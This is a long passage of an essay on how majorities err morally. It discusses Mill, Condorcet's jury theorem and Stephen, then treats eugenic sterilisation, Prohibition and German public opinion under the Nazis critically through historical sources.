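Mill called the claim that truth always wins in the end, which defenders of free speech often make, a pleasant falsehood. He was answering Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century critic, who had argued that persecution is a test that truth always passes. Mill replied that the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities had put it down every time. After Luther, they rooted Protestantism out of Spain and Italy. Mill thought that persecution succeeds unless the heretics are too numerous to persecute effectively, and that people are often as keen on error as on truth.

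Mill thought truth had only one advantage, which is that people keep rediscovering it until a rediscovery happens to come at a favourable time. Opposition to slavery followed roughly this course between antiquity and the 1780s. But there is no sign that anyone punished Gregory of Nyssa for his sermon against slavery, so an argument can fail through neglect as well as persecution.

But people also rediscover errors. Antisemitism, for example, has returned many times in many countries. Rediscovery favours truth only if true opinions survive criticism better than false ones, and Mill's history of persecution cannot establish that they do. He also expected the process to take "the course of ages", which is far too long for the people being wronged.

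### Permission to speak and willingness to listen

Speech can be legal but still unsafe, and even people who can speak safely may be ignored. Mill wrote about these problems as well as legal restrictions, but many later arguments about free speech concern only the law.

Mill thought that the law mattered. In 1857 a court in Cornwall sentenced Thomas Pooley to 21 months in prison for speaking offensive words about Christianity and writing them on a gate, although he received a pardon that December. But Mill believed that social stigma did more than the courts to keep the English quiet. For anyone who had to earn a living, he wrote, losing the means to do so was as bad as prison. He observed that social intolerance leads people to disguise their opinions rather than give them up. People who hide their doubts cannot discover how many others share them, so pluralistic ignorance can easily develop.

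Mill thought that free discussion required more than letting dissenters speak without suffering for it. People also had to hear opposing arguments from those who believed them and presented them as persuasively as possible, not just from a teacher who summarised them and attached a refutation.

Mill's argument about infallibility is mainly directed against legal bans and organised silencing. His larger claim, that discussion corrects errors, also depends on people tolerating dissent and engaging with its arguments. The Germantown protesters were allowed to speak, but their fellow Quakers did not seriously try to answer them.

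Mill also admitted that free discussion often makes committed partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. He expected discussion to benefit "the calmer and more disinterested bystander" instead. The British campaign against the slave trade supports his view, since it persuaded far more bystanders than planters.

Moral reform may not require complete social tolerance. James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge who became one of Mill's sharpest critics, thought that morality consists largely of the fear of other people's disapproval. Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993) explains that he considered this pressure far more extensive and important than the criminal law. Quakers eventually stopped owning slaves partly because their meetings threatened to expel them. Mill could reply that the meetings were punishing people for owning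 slaves, not for arguing that slavery was permissible. That is a real difference, but a Quaker in Philadelphia in 1790 would probably not have felt very free to defend slaveholding.

### Condorcet's theorem and the weight of a majority

If most people think a practice is acceptable, their agreement may be evidence that it is. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who opposed slavery, worked out when this is so. Suppose a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

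If three voters are each right 55% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 41%. The majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than a single voter.

With 101 voters, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are. The chance that exactly k voters are right is C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. Summing this over k from 51 to 101 gives about an 84% chance that the majority is right. With 1,001 voters, the chance is about 99.9%.

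By the same calculation, if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and the majority in a larger group is right even less often. Condorcet expected large assemblies to be ignorant and prejudiced on many questions, and he knew that a voter's chance of being right could then fall below one half. Mill estimated that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a difficult question, which gives little reason to expect a better chance.

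The theorem also requires independence, which means that one voter's mistake does not make another voter more likely to make it. Suppose that all 101 voters follow a single preacher who is right 55% of the time. Their unanimous vote will also be right 55% of the time. If they instead divide about equally among three preachers, who judge independently and are each right 55% of the time, the majority will be right about 57% of the time, as if only three people had voted. Independence also greatly affects how strong a vote is as evidence. For someone who began with even odds, a vote of 61 to 40 among independent voters would make the majority's answer nearly 68 times as likely to be right as wrong. A vote of 101 to 0 by one preacher's followers would make it only about 1.2 times as likely.

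People's judgements can lack independence even when nobody copies anyone else, because they may have read the same schoolbooks or depend on the same trade for their income. If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right on nine questions out of ten, but a shared prejudice reduces that chance to 10% on the tenth, they are still right 55% of the time on average. A typical vote would be about 61 to 40 for the right answer on the ordinary questions, and about 91 to 10 for the wrong answer on the tenth. Someone who trusted large majorities more than small ones would then be most confident where the voters were wrong. The numbers are invented, but they show why near-unanimous support for slavery among a colony's planters was poor evidence that slavery was acceptable.

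Mill wrote that people who are unsure of their own judgement rely on "the world", by which they mean their own party, sect, church or class. He added that the causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. The agreement of thousands of Londoners may therefore add very little to the opinion of one.

Discussion can help or harm a majority's judgement. If good arguments raise each of 101 voters' chance of being right from 45% to 55%, and they still judge independently, the majority's chance of being right rises from 16% to 84%. But if everyone defers to the most impressive speaker, the majority is only as reliable as that speaker. Condorcet also assumed that people vote for what they think is right, but a planter voting on abolition had a strong reason to vote for his own financial interest.

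### Stephen on acting without certainty

Governments often have to act without being certain they are right, as when they raise taxes or go to war, so it is not obvious why they should need certainty before banning an opinion they think dangerous.

Mill raised this objection himself. He replied that relying on an opinion because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from relying on it in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. A government that imposes a foolish tax may learn of its mistake from critics, but it may never find out if it also bans criticism of the tax.

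James Fitzjames Stephen, who came from a family of abolitionists, admired *On Liberty* when it appeared but changed his mind after serving in the government of India and watching Britain extend the vote. In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, published as a book in 1873, he argued that liberty is valuable only for its effects, so rulers should weigh it against compulsion case by case. He applied this to Mill's own example of the crucifixion of Jesus. Stephen thought Pontius Pilate was right to crucify Jesus if he believed, in good faith and on reasonable grounds, that it was necessary to keep the peace in Palestine.

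The philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the book a mostly unflattering review, but he thought Stephen had found the right arguments on this question. Mill was a utilitarian, who judged rules by their effects on human happiness. According to the summary of Sidgwick's *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, Mill forgot the limits of that method when he tried to establish absolute rules. This seems logically correct, because human fallibility does not prove that every possible ban would do more harm than good. Mill himself allowed the authorities to punish someone for telling an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor, though he thought anyone should be free to print the same claim in a newspaper.

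A serious weakness of weighing each ban separately is that the officials who do it usually share the prejudices of their time, so their judgement is least reliable on the questions where a mistake would be worst. Marcus Aurelius weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a ban and got the answer wrong. A firm rule against banning opinions will sometimes protect a harmful one, but it does not depend on officials recognising a moral truth that nearly everyone around them rejects.

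### Marcuse on unequal power to be heard

Marcuse objected that Mill's argument works only for people who can think for themselves. Mill had limited liberty to those capable of being improved by "free and equal discussion", and Marcuse argued that the citizens of rich democracies did not meet this condition. In his view, a few powerful interests controlled the media and taught people what to think, so the public repeated its masters' opinions as its own. He thought radical minorities could say what they liked because the majority would not take them seriously, and that free discussion therefore did little except make the existing order look fair.

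Marcuse called his remedy liberating tolerance. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Repressive Tolerance* describes it as withdrawing freedom of speech and assembly from movements on the Right while promoting progressive ones. Marcuse admitted that no existing government would do this.

Marcuse's diagnosis that debate is unequal is more convincing than his remedy of suppressing some opinions. The British debate about slavery, for instance, was hardly equal between planters and the people they enslaved. Mill's demand for real engagement also supports the diagnosis. But Marcuse did not explain who could be trusted to decide which opinions to suppress. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that his account gives the people no voice and leaves only a choice between the present repressive elite and a future liberating one.

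Suppressing opinions is also risky because the power to do so may go to people who are wrong. From 1836 to 1844 the United States House of Representatives refused to debate petitions against slavery, and several Southern states made it a crime to circulate abolitionist writings. Abolitionists responded by printing more pamphlets and finding more speakers, including former slaves. This was slow, but it did not require giving the government a power to suppress opinions that slaveholders were already using.

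### Speech that silences other people

Another objection is that protecting everyone's speech may leave some people less able to speak. Abuse and threats can frighten them into silence, and contempt can make others stop listening to them. Writing about pornography in 1993, the philosopher Rae Langton argued that speech can also change what a person's words count as. If pornography teaches men that women do not mean their refusals, a woman may say no and the man may not recognise that she has refused.

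A planter who had always heard that Africans could not reason might take an enslaved man's argument against slavery for insolence and never consider whether it was sound. Allowing everyone to speak would not solve this, because the planter would still not recognise that he was hearing an argument.

Mill noticed a milder form of the problem. He wrote that abuse by the majority deters people from stating unpopular opinions and from listening to them, and that restraining it was more important than restraining abuse by dissenters. He wanted public opinion, not the law, to restrain it. A defender of Mill can add that when a whole society refuses to take a group seriously, its legislators and judges will probably refuse too, so a law against speech that silences others may not protect the people who need it most. This is a good reason to be careful with such laws, but it doesn't show that answering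 back is always enough. Mill also said little about the burden on people who have to keep arguing for their own right to be treated as equals.

### Doubts about discussion itself

If people can be wrong about anything, they can be wrong about the value of discussion. Stephen thought they were, and denied that freedom of thought tends to lead to truth. Mill's main evidence that it does was that people seem on the whole to hold more rational opinions than irrational ones. He reasoned that human affairs would otherwise be in "an almost desperate state", but an enslaved person in Jamaica in 1800 might have said that they were.

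Mill's argument involves two claims. The first is that open discussion gives people a better chance of correcting an error than suppression does. Human fallibility supports this directly, because a society that bans criticism has to be right the first time. The second, stronger claim is that discussion will usually lead people to the truth, which psychologists can test. The first claim was enough for Mill to oppose censorship, but he needed the second to promise that majorities would eventually see what they were doing wrong.

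Knowing that people are fallible also doesn't help anyone choose between two sides of an argument. In 1790 it gave a British listener as much reason to doubt the abolitionists as the planters. Mill suggested trusting people who had looked for objections and answered them. Thomas Clarkson did well by that standard, but so did some of the clergymen who defended slavery in the American South, since they had answers to their opponents' biblical arguments.

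## Eugenics and Prohibition: confident moral reforms that were later rejected

People can also commit a grave wrong while trying to correct one. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children. In the early twentieth century it attracted many educated people who believed the public was neglecting a moral duty. Unlike the planters, most of them did not earn their income from the practice they defended. In the same decades, equally confident American reformers campaigned to ban alcohol.

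### A duty to future generations

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 and argued that humans should direct their own evolution through selective breeding. His followers claimed that heredity largely determines intelligence and character, and that the "unfit" were having more children than the "fit". *Racialization and Reproduction*, a study of California's sterilisation programme, lists crime, poverty and sexual deviancy among the problems eugenicists blamed on bad heredity.

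In the United States, the biologist Charles Davenport founded the Eugenics Record Office, where Harry Laughlin drafted a model sterilisation law. According to *Kallmann Syndrome*, the candidates for sterilisation included the "feeble-minded", the insane, epileptics, criminals, alcoholics, the blind, the deaf and the poor. The most common label was "feeble-minded", which doctors usually based on a mental test.

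Even opponents recognised the moral appeal of eugenics. In *Eugenics and Other Evils*, the English journalist G. K. Chesterton (1922) wrote that the movement rested on the belief that our first responsibility is to the baby not yet born. He reported that eugenicists wanted people to see marrying an invalid as a kind of cruelty to children. Concern for people who do not yet exist is reasonable, and it allowed eugenicists to think they were extending morality to a matter that earlier generations had left to God or chance.

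Sterilisation could also seem kinder than confinement. Many institutions kept "feeble-minded" people locked up for as long as they could have children, and supporters argued that the operation would let them go home and earn a living. *Reproductive justice for the haunted Nordic welfare state* recounts how Finnish medical experts called preventing "racially unfit" births "an obvious duty" of the thinking doctor.

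Eugenics had support across the political spectrum. Leonard (2005), in *Eugenics and Economics in the Progressive Era*, describes eugenic reform as popular and respectable. During the Progressive Era, roughly 1890 to 1920, Americans campaigned for labour laws and expert government, and Leonard finds that progressive social scientists were especially drawn to eugenics. Conservatives and socialists also supported it, according to the Cato Institute's *Progressivism's Tainted Label*. Steinbaum and Weisberger (2017), in *The Intellectual Legacy of Progressive Economics*, agree that early progressive economists held eugenic views but dispute how far this should count against the rest of their work.

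The public seems to have agreed with the experts. In a 1937 survey for *Fortune*, about two-thirds of Americans favoured sterilising "mental defectives", although polls of that period had the sampling problems Berinsky and colleagues describe.

### Buck v. Bell

In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let the heads of state institutions sterilise inmates whom they judged to have hereditary insanity or feeble-mindedness. Officials chose Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old inmate, for a test case. Her foster parents had sent her to an institution after their nephew raped her and she became pregnant. Her mother was already an inmate there. A social worker testified that Buck's baby, then about seven months old, had a look that was not quite normal.

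In *Buck v. Bell*, the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the order to sterilise Carrie Buck. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1927) wrote for the majority that the notices, hearings and appeals in the Virginia law protected patients' rights. He accepted the state's findings about heredity without examining the evidence, and said that if the findings were true, they justified the operation. He argued that since the nation could ask its best citizens to die for the public good, it could ask a lesser sacrifice of people "who already sap the strength of the State". He thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes, and concluded, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough."

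The comparison with vaccination is weak. Vaccination usually protects the person who receives it, and in the case Holmes cited, the penalty for refusing was a five-dollar fine. Buck would lose the ability to have children, and any benefit would go to other people.

The hearings were also less fair than Holmes made them sound. The people who wanted to sterilise Buck had appointed her guardian, according to Teaching American History's *The Progressive Era*. Her lawyer was a former member of the institution's board and called no witnesses. Mill would have wanted the judges to hear her side from someone who believed in it, but these arrangements meant that they did not. Buck's daughter made the honour roll at school before she died at eight.

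The majority included Louis Brandeis, one of the most admired progressives in American law. Two weeks after the decision, he published a famous opinion, joined by Holmes, defending free discussion as the remedy for bad ideas. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a Catholic, who gave no reasons. Berns (1953) remarked that we do not know whether Butler objected to compulsory sterilisation in principle or only thought that three generations of a family were too few to justify it.

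### The scale of sterilisation

By the start of 1928, American states had sterilised about 8,500 people. The eventual total was almost 70,000, including about 20,000 in California, according to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*. North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977.

Sweden, a democracy with a reputation for humane government, sterilised far more people relative to its population than the United States did. *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935–1975*, the report of an official inquiry (Steriliseringsutredningen, 2000), found that doctors performed nearly 63,000 sterilisations in that period. It estimated that about 21,000 were compulsory or close to it, just under 6,000 showed signs of persuasion or pressure, and about 31,000 were voluntary. Relative to 1940 populations, 21,000 Swedes were about 3.3 people per thousand and 70,000 Americans were about 0.5, so Sweden's rate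 of compulsory sterilisation was roughly six times as high.

Many Swedes at the time knew about the sterilisations but would have disputed the word "compulsory". From 1941 the law was based on consent in principle, but officials could make sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution, marrying or having an abortion. The inquiry found that people largely regarded these operations as voluntary because the patient could refuse.

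### Mistakes about heredity and mistakes about people

Eugenicists made serious factual errors. *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* points out that their statistics did not separate causes from associations, or nature from nurture. Poverty, for example, runs in families, but it can pass from parents to children without any gene for it.

Even if a single gene had caused feeble-mindedness, sterilisation would have worked slowly. Suppose the harmful version of the gene is recessive, so a child has the condition only if both parents pass it on. If that version makes up a fraction q of all copies of the gene in the population, and people choose partners without regard to it, then a fraction q² of people have the condition. A much larger fraction, 2q(1 − q), carry one harmful copy without having the condition. If nobody with the condition has children, the harmful version's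 share falls from q to q/(1 + nq) after n generations.

If one person in 100 has a recessive condition, 18% of the population are unaffected carriers. Sterilising every affected person would take 22 generations, or more than five centuries, to reduce that to one in 1,000. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist, replied that the condition would become about 17% rarer in the first generation, which he thought well worth having. Fisher's arithmetic was also correct, so the calculations could not settle whether anyone should be sterilised.

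The moral error was to think that officials could take away an innocent person's chance of having children whenever they expected the public to benefit. Doing so would have been wrong even if every diagnosis had been accurate. Holmes assumed that the state could demand this sacrifice and did not explain why Buck's wishes should count for so little. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* describes eugenics as combining naive genetics with discriminatory ideas about who should reproduce.

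The Swedish inquiry was more forgiving, and suggested that many decisions may have come from a sincere wish to do good, based on false beliefs. This is plausible for doctors who thought they were sparing children a miserable life, but it is a weaker defence of officials who wanted to save their municipality money, a motive the inquiry also mentions.

### The people who objected

Chesterton objected to eugenics mainly on grounds of liberty. He thought that founding a family was a free person's own adventure and none of the state's business, and that eugenics would give a few people control over the marriages of the many. He attacked a British bill to confine the "feeble-minded" because its definitions were loose enough to cover any sulky tramp or shy labourer. The bill had passed the House of Commons with applause from both parties. He warned reformers that a law "will obey its own nature,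 not yours", despite their promises to apply such laws gently.

Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in *Casti Connubii* (1930), a letter to the Catholic Church on marriage. He argued that the family is more sacred than the state, and that governments have no direct power over the bodies of people who have committed no crime. He did not reject every eugenic aim, and considered advice on having healthy children reasonable. Leon (2004) describes lay Catholic activists in the United States who fought sterilisation bills in state legislatures between 1927 and 1930. VoegelinView's *The Origins and Development of Catholic Opposition to Eugenics* shows that Catholic critics used scientific and political arguments as well as theological ones.

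Few people now share all the beliefs behind these objections. The same papal letter condemned contraception as "intrinsically vicious" and described the emancipation of women as a debasement of motherhood. Chesterton used crude racial language in his book, and critics accused him of antisemitism, as Cain notes in *G.K. Chesterton's essay "What Is Eugenics?" (1922)*. Suspicion of new ideas about sex and the family probably helped the pope and Chesterton to be right about sterilisation, although it led them to wrong conclusions on other questions.

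Other critics had secular reasons. Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal member of Parliament, fought the British bill on grounds of individual liberty. In 1916 the anthropologist Franz Boas argued that eugenicists were attributing to heredity what environment might have caused. The biologist Raymond Pearl, once a supporter, wrote in 1927 that eugenics had become a mixture of bad social science and prejudice about class and race.

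Geneticists were slower to object to eugenics in public than their knowledge might suggest. Thomas Hunt Morgan, the leading American geneticist, had misgivings by 1915 but did not publish his main criticisms until 1925. Many scientific critics of eugenics still wanted to improve human heredity. In 1939 a group of prominent geneticists declared that nobody could compare people's genetic worth fairly until everyone had roughly equal opportunities, but they still hoped for voluntary genetic improvement afterwards.

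### Prohibition

The American campaign against alcohol was about a century old when the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in 1919. The amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating drinks from 1920. In *From Prohibition to Regulation*, Levine and Reinarman describe its supporters as utopian moralists who expected the ban to solve the country's major social and economic problems. In Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, the historian Jack Blocker puts more weight on public health. Alcohol consumption had risen by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913, and campaigners had tried milder remedies for decades.

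Many supporters of Prohibition expected it to restrict other people's drinking. Blocker describes middle-class voters who drank at home but wanted to close the saloons, and who were shocked when Congress defined almost every alcoholic drink as intoxicating.

The country repealed the amendment in 1933, mainly because of the Depression, Blocker argues. Voters had elected Herbert Hoover, a supporter of Prohibition, in 1928, when the smuggling and gangsters were already well known. Four years later they wanted jobs and tax revenue. Two-fifths of Americans surveyed in the late 1930s still favoured national prohibition, so repeal did not reflect a sudden change in moral views.

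Supporters of Prohibition declared a total ban on alcohol to be a moral duty, but it failed to bring the social transformation they had promised, and later generations rejected it. They were right, however, that alcohol was doing great harm. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills 2004) estimates that the constitutional ban reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease, by 10 to 20 per cent. The effect on drinking is less certain. Consumption just after repeal was less than half its earlier level, which Blocker counts as a success, but *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* finds only a modest effect, and possibly an increase.

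American opinion has since moved partway back towards the reformers' view of alcohol, though not towards support for a ban. In Gallup's *Americans' Drinking Remains at Record Low* (2026), 51% of American adults said that one or two drinks a day are bad for health, up from 27% in 2001.

### Whom to believe in 1920

An American who sided with the reformers in 1920 would have supported votes for women and limits on child labour, but also Prohibition and compulsory sterilisation. Trusting experts would have worked no better, because many of the best-known scientists favoured eugenics and some doubters kept quiet. A follower of the Catholic Church would have been right about sterilisation but, by the standards of most people today, wrong about contraception and women's equality. Siding with dissenters would not have helped either, since Galton and his first followers had also been a small minority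 with an unpopular idea.

Open debate did not quickly stop eugenics. Chesterton, Boas and Pearl had all published their criticisms by the end of 1927, but nearly nine-tenths of American sterilisations took place after that. The historian Sven Widmalm says in Euronews' *How did Sweden sterilise up to 30,000 people against their will* (2023) that the Swedish programme ran in full public view, with "massive propaganda and little criticism". Every party except the Communists backed it. The Nordic countries also continued eugenic sterilisation after the war, when people knew that Nazi Germany had sterilised disabled people and then murdered them. The Swedish parliament replaced the law in 1975 with little discussion of the rights it had violated. A public reckoning came only in 1997, after the journalist Maciej Zaremba published *Rasren i välfärden* in a national newspaper.

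Britain had similar freedom of discussion, but a sterilisation bill failed there in 1931. Zaremba credits the Labour Party with blocking such proposals, while in the Nordic countries the Social Democrats initiated them. Freedom to object may have been necessary to defeat the British bill, but its opponents also needed enough votes.

Some of the people officials chose for sterilisation objected. In Utah in the early 1970s, a teenage boy protested violently when he learned of his planned operation, because he wanted children. A Swedish girl called Maj-Britt had missed much of her schooling because her family was poor, and she failed an intelligence test that consisted mainly of general knowledge questions. Officials sent her to an asylum and later had her sterilised, although her father opposed it. According to her nephew, the staff took her constant protests as a sign of mental illness.

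## Germany, 1933 to 1945: what ordinary people approved, rejected and knew

Historians who have studied German opinion under the Nazis in detail find that it was mixed. Most Germans seem to have accepted laws that pushed Jews out of public life, but many disliked seeing stormtroopers attack Jews in the street. By 1942 a large part of the population knew or suspected that the state was murdering Jews, and hardly anyone protested. Nazi Germany is nonetheless the usual example of a majority that failed to see the evil around it, and Graham and Levine both assume that a person who grew up there would probably have ended up on the regime's side.

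### Secret reports, police logs and diaries

Germans could not safely say what they thought, so historians rely heavily on secret reports about the public mood. The Gestapo, regional officials and the Security Service of the SS (SD) wrote these regularly for a small circle of leaders. Cesarani (2011), in *The Jews in the Secret Nazi Reports on Popular Opinion in Germany*, notes that historians began using the SD's reports in the 1980s, but that few of them studied the material on anti-Jewish policy. Researchers have since published nearly 4,000 of the regime's documents on the subject.

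Foreign diplomats also reported to their governments on German attitudes. The Social Democratic Party, which the Nazis had banned in 1933, collected accounts from informants inside Germany until 1940. Historians call these accounts the Sopade reports, after the German abbreviation for the party in exile.

All these reporters had reasons to distort what they heard. In *Inside Nazi Germany*, Peukert suspects that Gestapo officers sometimes made the mood sound worse than it was to support their own demands, and that informers enjoyed passing on spectacular rumours. The Social Democrats hoped to find opposition, though Peukert thinks they mostly resisted wishful thinking. Diplomats tended to explain the regime's anti-Jewish measures as a way to rally the nation rather than as ideology.

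Fear affected everything that observers of public opinion heard. In the lecture *Ordinary Germans and the ‘Final Solution’*, the historian Richard Evans quotes a Sopade report of March 1940, whose writer said that terror was making people hide their real opinions and pretend to approve. The writer thought that more and more people were also starting to conform in their thinking.

The historian Frank Bajohr compared the three collections in a chapter that Schrafstetter and Steinweis summarise. He found that, for the years before the war, all three showed a general antisemitic consensus in German society and widespread rejection of violence against Jews. This agreement is strong evidence, because a Gestapo officer, a Swedish diplomat and an exiled socialist were unlikely to make the same mistake. But the collections were not fully independent, because they all relied on what frightened people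 were willing to say. Complaining about disorder was safer than defending Jews, so the antisemitic consensus may have been somewhat weaker than it looked.

### Exclusion by law

The Nazis organised a boycott of Jewish businesses in 1933 and soon forced Jews out of many professions. The Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 took away their citizenship and banned marriage and sexual relations between Jews and other Germans.

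Four official reports from that autumn, collected in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Laws*, describe how people responded to the laws. The Berlin report described "satisfaction and enthusiasm", but its writer used the language of Nazi propaganda and may have been telling his superiors what they wanted to hear. The Munich police found widespread satisfaction with the ban on mixed marriages, though some businessmen worried about foreign boycotts. An official in Halle thought that even people outside the Nazi movement understood the laws, but complained that the educated classes had lost their racial instinct. In Aachen, a Catholic area, the public was unenthusiastic and welcomed only the prospect that the laws would end violent antisemitic actions, which a large part of the population opposed.

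The Aachen report is probably the most reliable, since its author had nothing to gain from admitting that a new law was unpopular. It also suggests how people could reject violence and still accept persecution. A Sopade report in Jewish Virtual Library's *German Public Opinion* describes a large crowd that gathered in May 1935 outside a Jewish shop whose windows had been smashed overnight, and openly condemned the attack until the police dispersed them. Someone in that crowd might have seen a law that promised to replace stone-throwing with fixed rules as an improvement.

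Some Germans objected to more than the violence. *The German Population and the Jews in the Third Reich* mentions devout Christians and Communists who openly opposed anti-Jewish measures, as well as people who found the measures too mild. But even opponents of the regime often shared its assumption that Jews were a problem. In 1939 the Confessing Church, a Protestant group that resisted Nazi control of religion, agreed that Germany needed "a serious and responsible racial policy". Carl Goerdeler, the leading civilian in the plot to kill Hitler, was deeply ashamed of the persecution and planned to repeal the Nuremberg Laws, but he and his co-authors justified this by saying that too few Jews would survive to endanger the German race.

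Historians disagree about where this consensus came from. Evans points out that the Nazis won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and then played down antisemitism in their campaigns because it attracted few voters. He thinks that propaganda and schooling after 1933 spread the belief in a "Jewish problem", especially among the young. Kater, in *Everyday Antisemitism in Pre-War Nazi Germany*, disputes the view that politicians created most of the hostility and looks for its roots among ordinary people. Both could be right, because economists who studied radio and support for the Nazis later found that propaganda tends to work best on people who already half believe it.

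The historian Mary Fulbrook drew on essays from 1939 in which people described their lives in Germany before and after Hitler came to power. The writers did not know that genocide would follow, so it could not colour their memories. *Review of Mary Fulbrook. Bystander Society* (McKinney, 2025) reports Fulbrook's finding that Germans were treating Jewish acquaintances differently well before the Nuremberg Laws required it. Many kept their distance in public but were kind in private, which gave them what Fulbrook calls "the moral glow of private dissidence" with little sacrifice.

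People could still refuse to conform in some areas of life. Farmers kept dealing with Jewish cattle traders despite Nazi pressure, because the trade was customary and profitable. Peukert concludes that persecution drew broad criticism mainly when it hurt the interests of the majority.

### The pogrom of November 1938

On 9 and 10 November 1938, after a young Jew had shot a German diplomat in Paris, Nazis across the country burned synagogues, wrecked shops and attacked Jews in their homes. The police sent about 30,000 Jewish men to concentration camps.

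Many Germans reacted with disgust. A Sopade report that Peukert reprints describes housewives who shopped for Jewish women after the authorities had forbidden anyone to sell them food. People in one town threw stones from a dark orchard at stormtroopers who were smashing up a shop. When a policeman protested that the Nazis had taken a Jewish woman from her maternity bed, they arrested him too. But in Berlin, Sopade informants heard women outside a burning synagogue say it was a pity there were no Jews inside.

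The mayor of Borgentreich estimated that at least 60% of local people were sorry for the Jews or did not understand the operation. Even if his number was right, it is hard to interpret. He wrote that people pitied the Jews particularly because their property had been damaged and the men had gone to concentration camps. A person can be sorry that a neighbour has lost his shop and still think that he should leave the country. By the mayor's estimate, as many as 40% were apparently not troubled at all, and nobody knows whether this rural district was typical.

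Other officials wrote more about the destruction of property than about pity for the Jews. In Lower Franconia, part of Bavaria, people complained that stormtroopers had thrown flour on a manure heap and a crate of eggs into the road when Germany was short of supplies. Many refused to give to the next charity collection. Yet most people approved of the punitive measures that followed, including a heavy fine the government imposed on the Jews.

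According to Schrafstetter and Steinweis, Wolf Gruner found that Berliners who condemned the pogrom expressed moral outrage and concern for the Jews, and said little about property. He used the logs of almost 300 Berlin police precincts and trials of people accused of maligning the regime. His conclusion differs from historians' long-held view, based on reports like those above, that Germans cared more about waste and disorder than about the victims.

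The two kinds of evidence have opposite biases. A regional official would rather tell his superiors about wasted eggs than about sympathy for Jews, and a farmer could complain about the eggs without getting into trouble. The official reports therefore probably understate how many people objected on moral grounds. But the police logs and trials mostly concern people who took the risk of speaking openly, and Berlin had more Jews and more left-wing voters than most places. Both moral and practical objections clearly existed, but the surviving evidence cannot show which were more common.

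Lore Walb had accepted the slogan that the Jews were Germany's misfortune. She still sensed that the pogrom was a great crime, but she suppressed the thought and wrote nothing about it in her diary. She gave this account almost sixty years later, when she had good reason to want to have noticed. The gap in the diary gives her account some support, since an enthusiastic Nazi without such misgivings might have celebrated the pogrom.

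### Small steps and waiting for others

After the war, the American journalist Milton Mayer spent a year in a German university town and got to know ten former Nazis, whom he wrote about in *They Thought They Were Free* (1955). One of them, a baker, told him that there had been no time to think because so much was going on. A colleague of Mayer's, a philologist who had been against Nazism in principle, agreed with the baker.

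The philologist said that each measure was only a little worse than the one before, so no single step seemed the right moment to resist. He thought that millions would have been shocked if the gassing of Jews in 1943 had come immediately after the "German Firm" stickers in shop windows in 1933. He waited for an outrage great enough that others would join him in resisting. When he voiced his fears in private, his colleagues called him an alarmist, and he could not prove them wrong because he did not know how things would end. This is close to pluralistic ignorance, although he suspected that some of them secretly agreed with him. Hearing his little boy say "Jewish swine" finally shook him.

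This account is convenient for someone who did nothing, because it implies that almost nobody could have noticed in time. But the philologist blamed men like himself more than the baker, because they had "sensed better".

A greater difficulty is that the shocking event he was waiting for arguably came in November 1938. Many Germans were appalled at the same time, and many of them could tell that others were too, but they did not resist together. The Sopade report that described the helpful housewives also noted that people spoke less openly after the pogrom, having realised that the Nazis could do whatever they wanted. McKinney quotes Fulbrook's judgement that "neither ignorance nor indifference" shaped people's responses that month, and that they were weighing risks against benefits. Gradual change therefore explains the acceptance of discrimination between 1933 and 1935 better than it explains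 the silence after 1938.

### What people knew by 1942

The philologist thought that only someone who had stood apart from Nazism from the beginning could see where it was going. Friedrich Kellner, a court official in the Hessian town of Laubach, was such a person. He had campaigned against the Nazis as a Social Democrat. According to an article on History News Network, he wrote in his diary in October 1939 that depriving Jews of their rights was unworthy of a cultured nation and that the curse of it would rest on the entire German people.

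On 28 October 1941 Kellner recorded what a soldier on leave had seen in occupied Poland. On SS orders, Ukrainians had lined up naked Jewish men and women in front of a long ditch and shot them. Screams still came from the ditch after it was filled in. Kellner believed that 99% of Germans bore direct or indirect guilt for the state of affairs. In a September 1942 entry, quoted on the blog David Meyer Creations, he wrote that the authorities had just taken away two local Jewish families. He had heard from a reliable source that SS units would murder them in Poland.

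Kellner had no special access to secrets, and Schrafstetter and Steinweis point out that millions of other Germans could have learned as much. Evans gives several examples. In March 1942 the SD reported that soldiers back from Poland were talking openly about the mass killing of Jews. In October the Nazi Party's head office complained about similar talk by men on leave. Victor Klemperer, a Jewish professor in Dresden whose non-Jewish wife protected him from deportation, had heard of Auschwitz by March 1942 and was calling it a "slaughterhouse" by October.

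From December 1942 the Allies also broadcast news of the genocide in German. An estimated 15 million Germans were listening to the BBC by then, although the penalty could be death. Goebbels, the propaganda minister, told his staff not to bother denying the reports and to accuse the British and Americans of atrocities instead.

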